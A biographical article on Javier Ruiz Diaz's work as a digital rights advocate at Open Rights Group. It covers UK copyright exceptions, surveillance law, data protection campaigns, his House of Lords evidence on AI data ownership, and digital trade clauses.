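# Javier Ruiz Diaz: career at Open Rights Group and in UK digital policy

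## Background and early work at Open Rights Group, to 2015

Javier Ruiz Diaz, who often signs as Javier Ruiz, is a UK-based advocate for digital rights, meaning human and consumer rights applied to the internet, software and data. He was policy director of Open Rights Group (ORG), a British campaigning organisation, and by October 2025 he was technology and human rights lead at Amnesty International UK.

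Little is public about his life before ORG. GISWatch's *Javier Ruiz*, an undated contributor profile on the site of a report series about the internet and rights, gives the fullest account. He had worked as a campaigner and organiser, and had spent some years working on citizen media platforms, where members of the public publish their own reporting, and helping social movements in Europe and Latin America with their digital work. The profile does not name any platform, movement, country or year. His published biographies do not mention his education or any legal or technical training.

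### Open Rights Group and how it works

ORG campaigns for privacy and free speech online. It began in 2005 with 1,000 people each giving £5 a month, as ORG recalled ten years later. In 2011 supporters' donations still made up about half its income, according to its *Annual Report 2012* (2012). Much of the rest came from the Open Society Institute, the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, the Sigrid Rausing Trust and FreeBMD, a volunteer project that transcribes birth, marriage and death records. ORG had six staff and a turnover of around £200,000 a year.

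With that budget ORG got supporters to email their MPs, filed freedom of information requests, published its own research and answered government consultations. Three people worked on relations with officials and ministers. ORG also went to court, sometimes as an intervener, a third party that a judge allows to submit arguments in someone else's case. It intervened when the internet providers BT and TalkTalk challenged the Digital Economy Act 2010, under which customers accused of copyright infringement could eventually be disconnected. The challenge failed on appeal. ORG and Privacy International also intervened in the case that Liberty brought with two MPs against the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which the court ruled unlawful in July 2015.

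Much of ORG's privacy work rests on data protection law, which governs how organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people. In these years the rules came from an EU directive that each member state wrote into its own law, and ORG thought the UK had done this badly. ORG's *Annual Report 2010* (2010) lists its complaints, including that people could not get damages for "moral harm" from unfair use of their data and that enforcement powers were weak. The UK's data protection regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

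### From open data campaigner to policy director

Ruiz Diaz probably joined ORG in 2010. On 23 September that year, in a mailing-list message titled *Free BMD and PD Calculators*, Hatcher (2010) mentioned a chat with ORG's "new open data campaigner" and gave Ruiz Diaz's address. (Open data is information, usually the government's, that anyone may reuse.) Ruiz Diaz (2010) replied within hours that the campaign was only starting and would work closely with FreeBMD. But FreeBMD's terms banned anyone from reproducing its data in any form, and he wrote that opening up those records would have to be part of the campaign.

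His job in the first two years was narrower than his later title suggests. He convened British open data groups to discuss policy, and by June 2011 he was coordinator of the Open Genealogy Alliance, according to his signature in *OGA Update* (Ruiz, 2011). FreeBMD paid for the work. He brought an interest in law to a field full of programmers. In *My open data interests. OpenStreetMap and placr.co.uk*, Ruiz (2011) wrote that most other groups were scraping data and building apps, while he cared about "the policy and rights aspects".

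In the 2012 report, ORG's chair, James Cronin, credited Ruiz Diaz with persuading GalaxyZoo, an online science project, to release about £200,000 worth of software for transcribing archives as open source. Ruiz Diaz also wrote ORG's posts against the Public Data Corporation, a planned state body for government data, and was the contact for ORG's October 2011 press release, *Government u-turn on vital public data*. ORG claimed to have forced a rethink, but this was only partly true, because the Public Data Group that followed would still sell maps and weather data, though with a separate board charged with getting more of it released openly.

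Ruiz Diaz was policy director by 13 May 2014, according to Open Rights Group's *ECJ Google Spain ruling raises concerns for online free speech*. Jim Killock, executive director since January 2009, was still ORG's main voice. He fronted most of the big campaigns, and between April 2014 and October 2015 he signed or co-signed about 26 posts on ORG's blog, compared with ten for Ruiz Diaz.

### The copyright exceptions of 2014

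Copyright shows how this division of labour worked, and how fragile a campaign victory can be. Before 2014, it was illegal in the UK to copy a CD you owned onto a computer. Saskia Walzel of the watchdog Consumer Focus explained in iTnews' *Campaigners close in on format shifting victory* that people had a right to back up only software. They also needed the owner's permission to reuse part of a film, song or logo in a parody.

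ORG wanted Parliament to add two exceptions to copyright law, one for private copying (often called format shifting) and one for parody. It had made the case for both to the Gowers Review of 2006 and the Hargreaves Review of 2011, two government-commissioned inquiries into intellectual property, and both reviews recommended them. ORG put more effort into parody because Consumer Focus was already working on private copying and ORG believed that nobody else would push for parody. Peter Bradwell, its copyright campaigner, launched the parody campaign in January 2012. The next month, ORG and a group of charities including Greenpeace wrote to the business department to say that the law hampered their campaigning. The campaign's petition drew more than 1,400 signatures, according to ORG's *Victory for digital rights as UK Government publishes changes to copyright law*.

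The government published its draft regulations on 27 March 2014. The private copying rule was modest. As Open Rights Group's *Thanks to ORG supporters copyright takes a great leap forward* explained, people could copy music, films and e-books that they had bought or received as gifts, convert them to other formats and store them in the cloud, but they could not pass the copies on. The rule did not cover computer programs. Open Rights Group's *Copyright* pointed out that, in practice, it also excluded DVDs and other copy-protected works.

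Rights holders objected to both measures. The BPI, the record companies' trade body, opposed private copying without a levy and argued that a parody right would make creators lose control of their work, according to Open Rights Group's *Lord Younger promises right to parody*. In much of the EU, buyers of music players and similar devices pay such a levy, which compensates rights holders. The British government refused to introduce one. According to IPso Jure (2015), a blog on intellectual property law, the government reasoned that shops had always priced music on the assumption that buyers would copy it for themselves, so rights holders had already been paid for the copies and had no loss to recover.

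Other reforms took effect on 1 June, but these two were left out of the batch at the last moment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, noted that Britons who ripped CDs were still infringing copyright. The House of Lords approved both reforms at the end of July. The minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, told peers that campaigners expose questionable business practice by parodying a company's own brand, which was very close to what ORG and the charities had written two years earlier. *'Right to parody' becomes law* (2014), on the comedy news site Chortle, called ORG "instrumental" in the lobbying. The exceptions came into force on 1 October 2014.

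The private copying exception lasted less than ten months. The Musicians' Union, UK Music and the British Academy of Songwriters took the government to court, putting their members' losses at £58 million a year, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Top IP Lawyer Gives Her View On Latest Developments*. EU law let a country allow private copying only if rights holders received fair compensation, so the government had to show that the harm was close to zero. In June 2015 Mr Justice Green held that its evidence did not show this, and in July he quashed the regulations. He did not rule out an exception without compensation. New private copies were unlawful again, but existing ones did not automatically become so, IPso Jure noted, and the record industry had for years chosen not to sue anyone for format shifting. The parody exception was in a separate regulation and survived.

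Ruiz Diaz's documented role in this was small. He signed ORG's blog post of 30 July 2014, "Victory: format shifting and parody clear last hurdle", while Killock provided the press quotation in Open Rights Group's *Copyright exceptions for parody and format shifting become law*. In September he wrote two more posts on copyright, one of them against ten-year prison sentences for online infringement. No headline on ORG's blog in the summer of 2015 mentions the quashing.

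### Privacy, filters and government data

His own reasoning is clearer in his posts on personal data. On 13 May 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that Google must remove certain search results about Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard. Searching his name brought up an old newspaper notice about the auction of his home for debt. ORG's press release that day quoted Ruiz Diaz warning of "online censorship". His post for ORG two days later, *Landmark ruling by European Court on Google*, was much more divided. He welcomed the finding that Google had to obey European data protection law wherever it sold advertising in a member state, and he accepted that outdated information can cost someone a job. The court had also found that this "right to be forgotten" needed no new law, because existing law already required companies to keep personal data accurate and relevant.

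He objected that the ruling gave people a new way to bury true stories. Someone who wanted a story taken down would have to prove libel, but could now ask Google to delist it under data protection law, leaving it online but hard to find. He expected Google to find it cheaper to delete links automatically than to weigh each request against freedom of expression. He wanted a legal authority, not a private company, to make these decisions.

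Government data sharing put him in a different position because he took part in the talks. The Cabinet Office (2014) had proposed removing barriers to linking databases across departments, and it invited privacy groups to help shape the plans before any formal consultation. ORG had been in the talks since December 2013 and had agreed to keep the detailed discussions confidential. Open Rights Group's *How will government share your data?*, his post of 29 May 2014, partly explains that arrangement to supporters. The plans covered research and statistics, services aimed at particular groups such as families in need, and the £37 billion the government said it lost each year to fraud, error and debt.

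He did not reject data sharing outright. He thought some of the legal barriers between departments were pointless and others protected people. Officials had told him of files they could not open without specialist software and of departments that refused to share data even where the law already allowed it. A new legal power would solve neither problem. He asked for evidence that more data would produce better results, a public register of sharing agreements, and separate handling of tax records. More than 300,000 people had signed petitions against plans that they feared would let the tax authority sell its data. He also worried that people who depend on public services would end up with less privacy than everyone else. ORG later disclosed in *ORG’s response to data sharing consultation*, as a campaigning body has to, that he sat on the group checking the responses to the government's eventual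 consultation, which gave him unusual access.

He was much blunter about internet filters. In July 2013 the four largest broadband providers agreed with the government to offer new customers a "family-friendly" filter, as SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014) recounts, and a year later the communications regulator, Ofcom, reported on progress. Ruiz Diaz's response, Open Rights Group's *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters*, highlighted the take-up among new customers: 4% at Virgin Media, 5% at BT, 8% at Sky and 36% at TalkTalk. He explained that TalkTalk's figure had been 20% when customers had to choose the filter themselves, and rose to 36% after the company ticked the box for them in advance. Ofcom had left the low figures out of its executive summary, and he called the report biased.

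He then interpreted the figures as a public verdict against "information controls", but they were not enough to show this. Ofcom had not asked which households had children, as he himself complained, so a low figure may reflect hostility to filters or simply many customers with no child at home.

Ruiz Diaz's post for Open Rights Group (ORG) of 21 August 2015, *Police body worn cameras raise security and privacy concerns*, responded to a report by the broadcaster Sky. British police were uploading footage from the cameras to Evidence.com, a subsidiary of the American stun-gun maker TASER, which stored it on Amazon's servers. ORG had asked the company in May how it complied with data protection law, and TASER replied that only its customers, the police, could answer. Ruiz Diaz concentrated on who held the encryption keys. Deleting a file from a cloud service is hard to guarantee because copies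 sit on many disks, so destroying the key is more reliable. It was also unclear whether Evidence.com's staff could decrypt the footage. He wanted encryption that only the police and their auditors could undo. He was undecided about the cameras themselves. Constant recording would hold officers to account, but it would also film bystanders and give the police a record of everyone at a demonstration, whom facial recognition software might later identify.

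One legal route he mentioned for sending such footage to the United States was Safe Harbor, a 2000 arrangement under which American companies self-certified that they adequately protected Europeans' data. Less than seven weeks later, on 6 October 2015, the EU's top court declared it invalid. The case arose from a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, that Facebook's transfers exposed his data to the US National Security Agency, whose surveillance Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013.

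Killock again gave the press statement, and Ruiz Diaz wrote Open Rights Group's explanation, *Why the CJEU ruling on #SafeHarbor is a landmark victory*. He explained that Safe Harbor bound companies but not the US government, so US security law overrode companies' promises, and Europeans had no remedy in US courts. About 4,000 lesser-known companies relied on the scheme alongside the big internet firms. He expected many of them to fall back on contracts but doubted that these would hold up, because they might conflict with the same US security laws. He wrote that the United States would ultimately have to change its law.

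## Policy director at Open Rights Group, 2016 to 2020: surveillance, data protection and AI

Surveillance took up much of ORG's time in 2016. In November 2015 the government had published a draft Investigatory Powers Bill, which would bring the surveillance powers of the police and the intelligence agencies into one law. Killock spoke for ORG at most stages of the bill's passage. When the government dropped a planned Privacy and Civil Liberties Board in September 2015, ORG quoted Ruiz Diaz as saying that the plan had not gone far enough, but that oversight of the agencies needed more input from civil society, not less.

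### The argument over bulk powers

The most disputed part of the bill was its four bulk powers, which let intelligence agencies collect data on large numbers of people, most of whom are not suspects. Bulk interception captures communications as they travel. Bulk acquisition takes phone and internet companies' records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. Bulk personal datasets are databases covering many people, such as passport records. Bulk equipment interference is large-scale hacking.

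The Prime Minister asked David Anderson QC, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, whether the agencies had an operational case for these powers. The House of Lords put off examining the relevant parts of the bill until he reported, on 19 August 2016. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, were already using the first three powers, and Anderson found the case for those proven. For bulk hacking he found a distinct case that was not yet proven. He wrote in the summary of his *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) that other techniques could sometimes do the same job, but would often be less effective, more dangerous, more expensive, more intrusive or slower. His one major recommendation was a Technical Advisory Panel of security-cleared experts from universities and industry to tell the overseers how technology was changing.

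Ruiz Diaz responded for ORG the same day. In *ORG responds to David Anderson's review of bulk surveillance*, he said the review gave "only one side of the story", the usefulness of the powers to the state. Anderson would probably have agreed, since he stressed in his summary that nobody had asked him whether the powers were desirable or what safeguards they needed, and that these were questions for Parliament. So the complaint was about the question the government had chosen to ask and what ministers would do with the answer.

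He set out the argument at length in an Open Rights Group blog post, *Review of bulk surveillance powers gives one side of the argument*, which the group's *ORG policy update 26 August 2016* credits to him. He accepted that showing a power is useful helps to establish that it is necessary. But he argued that a necessary power can still be disproportionate, and that no number of successful operations can settle whether a democracy should collect and analyse the communications of whole populations. Liberty, the civil liberties group, went further. Just Security, an American site on security law, quotes it as saying that testing whether the powers were useful had not even proved they were necessary.

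Anderson had answered critics by citing secret material they would never see. Ruiz Diaz wrote in the same post that this reduced the argument to whether one trusted Anderson to vouch for the agencies. Others had complained that the review was rushed, but he thought more time would have changed nothing, given the review's question and sources. He was more critical of its treatment of hacking. Documents leaked by Snowden described GCHQ operations that had disturbed internet traffic across whole countries, including Pakistan, and Anderson had not engaged with them. Ruiz Diaz also thought Anderson had not taken seriously the risk that hacking leaves ordinary users' devices open to other attackers.

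His most practical point was that if other methods exist and are merely cumbersome, Parliament can ask whether protecting everyone else's privacy justifies the extra trouble. This is a good question, but he made it look easier than it was. He described the alternatives as cumbersome, slower or less effective, and left out Anderson's finding that they would often be more dangerous and more intrusive as well. If that finding is right, giving up a bulk power might sometimes leave the people under investigation with less privacy.

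Ruiz Diaz worried most about the slow effect of secrecy and constant monitoring on democracy and on how individuals develop. He gave no evidence of this effect, which is much harder to document than a foiled plot. Anderson had remarked that people lose hope when the state looks powerless against threats. In reply, Ruiz Diaz attributed the hopelessness to economic crises, technological change and international upheaval, none of which mass surveillance would cure.

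Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act, including all four bulk powers, in November 2016. The Act also created the Technical Advisory Panel. Ruiz Diaz had supported the idea of a panel without much enthusiasm, because government advisory boards have a mixed record and he wanted technically skilled people inside the bodies that authorise and oversee surveillance.

Secret evidence was still a problem in July 2018, when ORG responded to a request from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, the new oversight body, for comments on bulk warrants. The submission opens with a disclaimer that its arguments rest partly on "partial, leaked and incomplete information". Outside groups have little other evidence when they argue that a secret programme is disproportionate.

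### Two demands on the Data Protection Bill

From autumn 2017, ORG's legislative work focused mainly on the Data Protection Bill. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was due to apply from May 2018, and the bill was meant to fit it into British law and settle the choices the regulation left to each country. ORG sent peers a general briefing in October 2017 and then concentrated on two changes to the bill.

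ORG wanted to remove the immigration exemption in Schedule 2 of the Data Protection Bill. The exemption let an organisation set aside people's data rights, including the right to see their own file, where respecting them would prejudice "the maintenance of effective immigration control" or the investigation of activities that might undermine it. ORG campaigned against this with the3million, a group representing EU citizens in the UK, whose members would soon have to apply to the Home Office for permission to stay. If the Home Office refuses someone because of a mistake in its records, that person needs the records to prove the mistake. Ministers replied that the exemption was not a blanket ban and that officials would apply it case by case, for example where disclosure would warn an overstayer that enforcement was coming. ORG circulated a point-by-point rebuttal in December 2017, and the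 two groups briefed MPs again in February 2018, but the exemption became law in the Data Protection Act 2018.

The two groups then went to court, losing in the High Court in October 2019 but winning in the Court of Appeal in May 2021. The appeal judges held that the GDPR allows such an exemption only if the legislation itself contains specific safeguards, and this one had none. The government wrote a new version. The High Court found it unlawful in March 2023 because it still left too much to Home Office policy, and the Court of Appeal agreed that December. The government amended the exemption again in 2024. ORG had asked for the exemption to be repealed in 2017, but won only stricter conditions for using it.

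ORG also wanted non-profits to be able to complain without anyone's instruction. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to act for them, and each country can choose to let non-profits act without that authorisation. Clause 173 of the bill covered only authorised complaints, so ORG drafted an amendment to allow the others, citing research by the consumer group Which?. Ruiz Diaz argued that the gap mattered most in complicated systems such as AI, where people may not know that their data has been used against them and so will never instruct a lawyer or a charity.

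The government preferred to leave the decision to the person affected. Parliament compromised with section 189 of the Act, which required ministers to review the question later. ORG repeated its case to the review in October 2020. In February 2021 the government decided against the change, saying there was too little evidence that the existing arrangements were failing. Such evidence may be hard to find, because the measure was meant to help people who do not know they have a complaint.

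### What people understood of the GDPR

ORG had some evidence of its own on this point from a project funded by the regulator, the ICO. Ruiz Diaz worked on the project, "Making new privacy rights protect and enable people's financial futures", with his colleague Ed Johnson-Williams. Their interim report, dated June 2018, reviewed the debate about the GDPR, public awareness of it and other projects in the field. The final report, *Public Understanding of GDPR*, followed in January 2019 and looked at how people understood data protection and how organisations could explain it better. Most guidance until then had focused on helping businesses comply.

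Awareness of data protection rights was low. People had heard of consent but did not understand what it meant under the GDPR. The report recommended explaining rights through examples, when someone has a problem to solve, and letting people use their rights electronically. It asked organisations to seek consent separately for each use of data instead of bundling the requests, and to reconsider whether "privacy policy" was the best name for the document. Its findings also weaken the government's position on Article 80, since people who do not know their rights are unlikely to authorise anyone to enforce them.

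ORG continued to criticise the ICO after receiving the money. In July 2020 it asked a Commons committee to hold the regulator to account for failing to enforce the law during the coronavirus crisis.

Most of ORG's policy writing from these years carries no author's name, so it is hard to tell how much of it was his own. He is named on the interim report, on *Digital Handcuffs* (September 2018), which he wrote with Slavka Bielikova, and on a 2020 briefing about the trade agreement with Japan. The fullest statement of his own views from this period is on AI.

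### Evidence to the House of Lords on AI

The House of Lords set up a temporary committee in June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. Ruiz Diaz appeared before it on 31 October 2017, alongside Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International and Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute, according to UK Parliament's *"Who should own your data?" Committee asks experts* (2017). ORG did not put his briefing notes online until 16 April 2018, the day the committee published its report. The committee was also a good audience for ORG's other campaign, because its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, was leading peers' scrutiny of the Data Protection Bill, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B brings your concerns on the Data Protection Bill*.

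The committee wanted to know who should own data. Ruiz answered in his notes, *Brief for oral evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee*, that nobody can own pure data as property in the UK, citing a 2014 Court of Appeal ruling involving the publisher Datateam. Data is instead covered by a complicated mix of intellectual property, contract, confidentiality and data protection law. A hospital that shares patient records with an AI company therefore cannot rely on owning the data, and its share of whatever the company builds depends on the contract and on who holds the intellectual property.

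He thought public bodies were bad at this kind of bargaining. In his view, AI had advanced because so much training data had become available, so data mattered at least as much as software, and the NHS was in a stronger position than it realised. The Confederation of British Industry told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence almost the opposite, that raw data has no intrinsic value and that companies create the value through their expertise. Other witnesses wanted individuals to control their own data and perhaps sell it. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), took no side. It called for "conceptual clarity" and noted that experts were still debating whether data could be a kind of property.

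#### DeepMind's contracts

His main example was DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. It was already notorious in this field because the ICO had found in July 2017 that the Royal Free hospital trust broke data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. Ruiz Diaz was interested instead in who owned the results. In contracts available online, DeepMind claimed all the "Developed IP" from its work with the NHS, a term that covered inventions, software, data, algorithms and know-how.

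He illustrated what this could mean with the NHS's standard algorithm for acute kidney injury, which helps hospitals make consistent decisions. Several expert committees had agreed on it, so it would be very difficult for anyone to claim ownership and restrict its use. But a computer could now produce an improved version from patient data and NHS resources, and DeepMind would claim all of it.

He doubted that the law supported so broad a claim. Under British copyright law, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. Ruiz Diaz argued that these arrangements should include supplying the training data, because the more a system learns from data, the less its output depends on the original programmer. On that reading, a hospital that supplied data might have its own claim. He saw similar difficulties in patent law, and he recognised that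 some outputs might not count as copyright works at all. He also pointed out that a company can use a contract to secure most of the commercial benefit, whatever copyright law would otherwise provide. He acknowledged that DeepMind had so far published its findings in openly available research papers, but he worried that nothing guaranteed it would continue.

The committee came close to his view on the NHS. It warned that there must be "no repeat" of the Royal Free controversy and that a "piecemeal approach", in which each trust struck its own deal, could lead hospitals to undervalue their data, as National Health Executive reported. It told NHS England to urgently work out a consistent approach to data-sharing agreements, according to Digital Health (2018). Other witnesses had also pressed the point, including Dr Mike Lynch, who told the peers that AI companies could get NHS data for free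 and then hold the health service "to ransom" when selling the product back.

#### Opening models to inspection

Ruiz Diaz wanted outsiders to be able to examine AI systems. Most ethical principles for AI require some transparency. He suggested that people might only fully trust open source software, as was already the practice in computer security. He knew companies would resist. An engineer at a leading AI company had told ORG that the company could not fully share what its system had learned without sharing the whole model.

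Open Rights Group's *Oral evidence to House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* summarises Ruiz Diaz's position as a case for "truly open IP in AI", but his notes allow for more limited openness. He suggested that a company could let others inspect its software without giving them the right to reuse it. Anyone testing whether results can be replicated would also need the data. For this he borrowed an idea from medicine, where regulators can check the trial data for certain drugs but rivals must wait some years before exploiting it commercially. He also conceded that some kinds of machine learning would remain hard to explain even with access to all the code.

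The committee asked companies to make their systems more intelligible. It warned that if they failed, regulators might have to prohibit opaque technology in sensitive areas of life. This warning was tougher than anything in his notes on transparency, though it still let companies act first.

#### Data trusts and regulators

Two weeks before the hearing, a review for the government by Professor Dame Wendy Hall and Dr Jérôme Pesenti had proposed "data trusts" to make it easier for organisations to share data. The trusts would be agreed sets of relationships within a repeatable framework, not legal bodies. Ruiz Diaz broadly supported better access to data but thought the idea needed much more discussion. He thought the review treated the distribution of benefits as an afterthought to commercial exploitation, and he wanted the trusts to settle both how benefits were distributed and what was in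 the public interest. He also objected that a general framework would not tell people, each time their data was used, who was using it and for what. He complained that the review treated concerns about data as obstacles to get round, when some of them might be reasons to stop a project.

The peers also had doubts. They noticed that "data trust" had different meanings in the review and in their own witnesses' evidence, and that one version would let individuals choose whether to join and have a say in how it was run. They asked ministers about the value of public and personal data but got no answer. They still endorsed data trusts as one of the new mechanisms the country needed.

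He opposed creating a single AI watchdog. He argued that AI raises different issues in each sector, so a new body would overlap with existing ones and still leave gaps. The ICO already covered data privacy, but its remit was too narrow to deal with discrimination, competition or financial abuse. He wanted the equality regulator to understand how machine learning discriminates and the Intellectual Property Office to start work on copyright and patents. He also proposed an independent expert body to support regulators with advice, issue guidance and investigate at the public's request. If a company withheld information, the relevant regulator would open a formal investigation.

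The committee agreed with half of this. It wrote that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators were best placed to act, provided they had enough money. It gave the job of finding gaps in regulation to the Government Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, both created by the government, and did not ask for a body that would take up requests from the public. It was also more satisfied than he was with data protection law. He had told the committee that the GDPR gave people "very limited rights" to explanations and that the bill needed numerous improvements. The committee concluded that the GDPR and the bill together appeared to address many of its witnesses' concerns.

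#### Procurement first

The committee asked each witness for one recommendation, and he chose guidelines for buying AI in the public sector, to ensure the public benefits. This recommendation follows from the rest of his argument, because if contracts can override intellectual property law, a hospital or department has its best chance to keep a share of the results or insist on inspection when it signs one. The recommendation also required no new regulator or change to copyright.

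The peers did take up procurement, but for a somewhat different purpose from Ruiz Diaz, who had asked what the public would get back from any supplier, large or small. They wanted "targeted procurement" to boost AI development and use. Rutter (2018), in *Whitehall can 'curb power of tech giants'*, reported that they also saw new purchasing rules and wider access to public data as ways to stop companies such as Amazon and Facebook from becoming too dominant. ORG was still asking for a change in August 2026, when its *AI and the Public Sector* (2026) recommended that government amend its AI procurement to avoid dependence on single vendors and develop open source alternatives.

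## Digital trade, consumer rights and advisory posts, 2018 to 2025

While the UK belonged to the EU, the European Commission negotiated its trade agreements. After the vote to leave, the government prepared to make its own. In 2018 it consulted the public on trade deals with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and on joining the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a bloc of eleven Pacific countries. ORG responded to all four consultations on 23 November 2018. Ruiz Diaz signed the responses on the three single-country deals. The CPTPP response has no named author but opens with the same argument as the other three.

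Trade mattered to a privacy group because recent agreements contain digital trade rules on data flows, software and online services. A government that signs them accepts limits on the laws it can pass later. In *Submission to UK consultation on a new Free Trade Agreement*, which discussed the US deal, Ruiz (2018) objected that ministers negotiate in secret and usually publish the text when it is too late to change it. The treaty then has no expiry date, and no proper court can develop its rules or strike them down. Trade treaties also tend to prevail over other treaties because they are easier to enforce. A country that loses a dispute can face tariffs on goods unrelated to the dispute.

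He called digital trade deals "an existential threat to digital rights" and wanted the government to keep the subject out of the US agreement. That meant turning down some things ORG wanted. The US had proposed rules against arbitrary web blocking, which ORG had campaigned against for years, and rules to protect internet companies from liability for what their users post. He argued that companies could use trade arbitration to defend their interests but citizens could not use it to enforce their rights, and that attractive clauses would make it easier to accept a package ORG otherwise opposed. He was less sure about data localisation, where a government makes companies keep data inside the country, but he did not want trade negotiators to settle the question. Localisation can help the state to censor, but some digital rights groups thought it might also reduce a few American companies' control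 over the world's data.

In *Submission to UK consultation on a new Free Trade Agreement with Australia*, Ruiz (2018) conceded that the UK does little trade with Australia, but worried about the precedent the agreement could set. Australia, Singapore and the US had done most to spread e-commerce clauses, which appeared in at least 69 regional trade agreements by September 2017.

ORG's campaign produced only 407 responses to the US consultation, compared with 145,905 from the campaign group 38 Degrees, according to the UK government's *Summaries of consultations on future FTAs published*.

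### The UK-Japan agreement and data adequacy

In October 2020 the UK signed a trade agreement with Japan, its first new one since Brexit. Most of it copied the EU's agreement with Japan, and many commentators dismissed the differences as minor. According to Open Rights Group's *Report and Accounts* (2022), ORG was then working on digital trade with the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, in a three-month project funded by the philanthropic organisation Luminate.

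Ruiz (2020) argued in *Briefing* on 5 November that a few additions on digital trade in the UK-Japan deal signalled a move away from EU data policy and towards the looser Asia-Pacific model. He found it shocking that the government had not modelled the effect of these provisions in its economic assessment of the deal. Two days later, the Oxford academics Jones and Kira (2020) told MPs in *The Digital Trade Provisions in the New UK-Japan Trade Agreement* that the deal was a "strategic departure" from the EU's approach.

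The data clause stops either government from restricting business transfers of data, including personal data, across borders. The EU had not accepted such a clause from Japan, agreeing only to revisit the subject within three years. The UK text makes an exception for restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a trade barrier, and go no further than the objective requires.

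Ruiz Diaz thought this looked reasonable on paper but rarely worked. The wording comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), where, he wrote, only one of 44 public policy exceptions had met every requirement by 2015, in a case about asbestos. But that figure covers only measures that another country chose to challenge, and no country had challenged the GDPR. He attributed the lack of a challenge to the EU's power, and warned that the UK, a smaller player, "may not be so lucky".

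His main worry was adequacy, the EU's formal recognition that another country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to its own. Companies can send data to a recognised country without special legal arrangements. The UK needed this recognition after Brexit and did not yet have it.

He described a route by which Europeans' data might escape protection. The agreement commits both countries to having data protection laws, but it accepts laws that only enforce companies' "voluntary undertakings", a phrase CPTPP members had chosen to cover self-regulation. Japan had also promised the US unrestricted data flows. To win its own adequacy decision, Japan had agreed to limit what happened to EU data after it arrived, but it was unclear whether those limits would cover data from the UK. If not, data could travel from the EU through the UK and Japan to the US with few safeguards.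 He called this "data washing", by analogy with money laundering, and thought the deal could be the final straw for the UK's adequacy.

The consumer group Which? also thought the agreement raised questions about adequacy. In *UK-Japan trade agreement endangers privacy*, Open Rights Group (ORG) said it wanted Parliament to make the government freeze the clauses. On 2 December a cross-party group of MPs wrote to the trade secretary, Liz Truss, to complain that they had too little time and analysis to judge the digital clauses. ORG later credited its campaign with forcing debates in both Houses. The agreement took effect on 1 January 2021 with the clauses intact.

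The UK government rebutted the briefing in *UK-JP CEPA*, an explainer on the agreement. An annex on "misinformation in the public domain" repeats his data-washing passage almost word for word without naming him. The government replied that the deal removed only "unjustified" barriers and left UK data protection law unchanged. It also answered the question he had left open, saying that the UK had preserved the effect of the EU's adequacy decision on Japan, so the limits on sending data onward would cover British data too. This was a good answer about the law as it stood, but it did not address what would happen if a trading partner called that law an unjustified barrier, which the UK could not decide on its own.

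At the Commons International Trade Committee on 27 January 2021, Ruiz Diaz argued that Japan had made incompatible promises (*Oral evidence*, 2021). He said its treaty with the US would probably override its unilateral commitment to protect European data, though he stressed that nobody had tested this. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of a trade think tank, disagreed with almost all of this argument. He said the GDPR explicitly forbade the onward transfers, and that most mainstream lawyers thought it met the conditions for an exception. He added that Canada, Japan and New Zealand had all joined the CPTPP while holding EU adequacy decisions, and nobody had brought a case against them. Emily Jones, one of the Oxford academics, called the legal question "very contested" and said the EU itself would not sign such a clause. Lee-Makiyama's three examples are still the best evidence against the briefing,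 because they show that a country can keep both commitments for years if nobody brings a case.

Ruiz Diaz also told the committee what losing adequacy would cost. With Duncan McCann of the New Economics Foundation and Oliver Patel of University College London, he had interviewed dozens of lawyers and business people. They estimated compliance costs of between £1 billion and £1.6 billion, including about £2,000 for each of the smallest firms. The new duties would formally fall on EU companies sending data to the UK, but he expected British suppliers to pay because their customers would otherwise go elsewhere.

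The Japan trade deal did not stop the European Commission from recognising UK data protection as adequate on 28 June 2021, or from renewing that decision for six years in December 2025. The 2021 decision excluded data transferred for immigration control because ORG and the3million had just won their appeal over the immigration exemption.

### The source code clause

A source code clause limits when a government may make a company disclose its source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. The CPTPP version forbids governments to demand source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software, or products containing that software. Open Rights Group's *Response to consultation on the UK joining the CPTPP* explained that the clause applies to "mass-market" software and excludes critical infrastructure.

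The UK-Japan version also protects the "algorithm expressed in that source code", which the treaty defines as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or getting a result. Ruiz traced this addition to the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The ban does not cover voluntary disclosure or government procurement, and it has exceptions for courts and regulators, which Ruiz acknowledged were more elaborate than those in the EU's agreement with Japan.

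Companies want the clause mainly because of China, which for years made foreign firms hand over source code to do business there. Copyright protects the code as written but not the idea behind it, so a company may depend on secrecy to stop a rival from rebuilding its product. Lee-Makiyama told the International Trade Committee that intellectual property law does not necessarily cover this kind of asset. He thought the exceptions in the Japan deal allowed most disclosures that liberal democracies would consider legitimate.

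Ruiz Diaz had already argued to the Lords in 2017 that outsiders should be able to inspect AI models. In his 2018 response on the US deal, he listed ordinary reasons for a government to look at code, such as checking voting machines, casino slot machines and car emissions. He added that a government may also want companies to publish taxpayer-funded software. He worried more about protecting algorithms as well as code, because people challenging a decision about credit or a court sentence need to know the logic behind it, and the GDPR sometimes gives them a right to that information.

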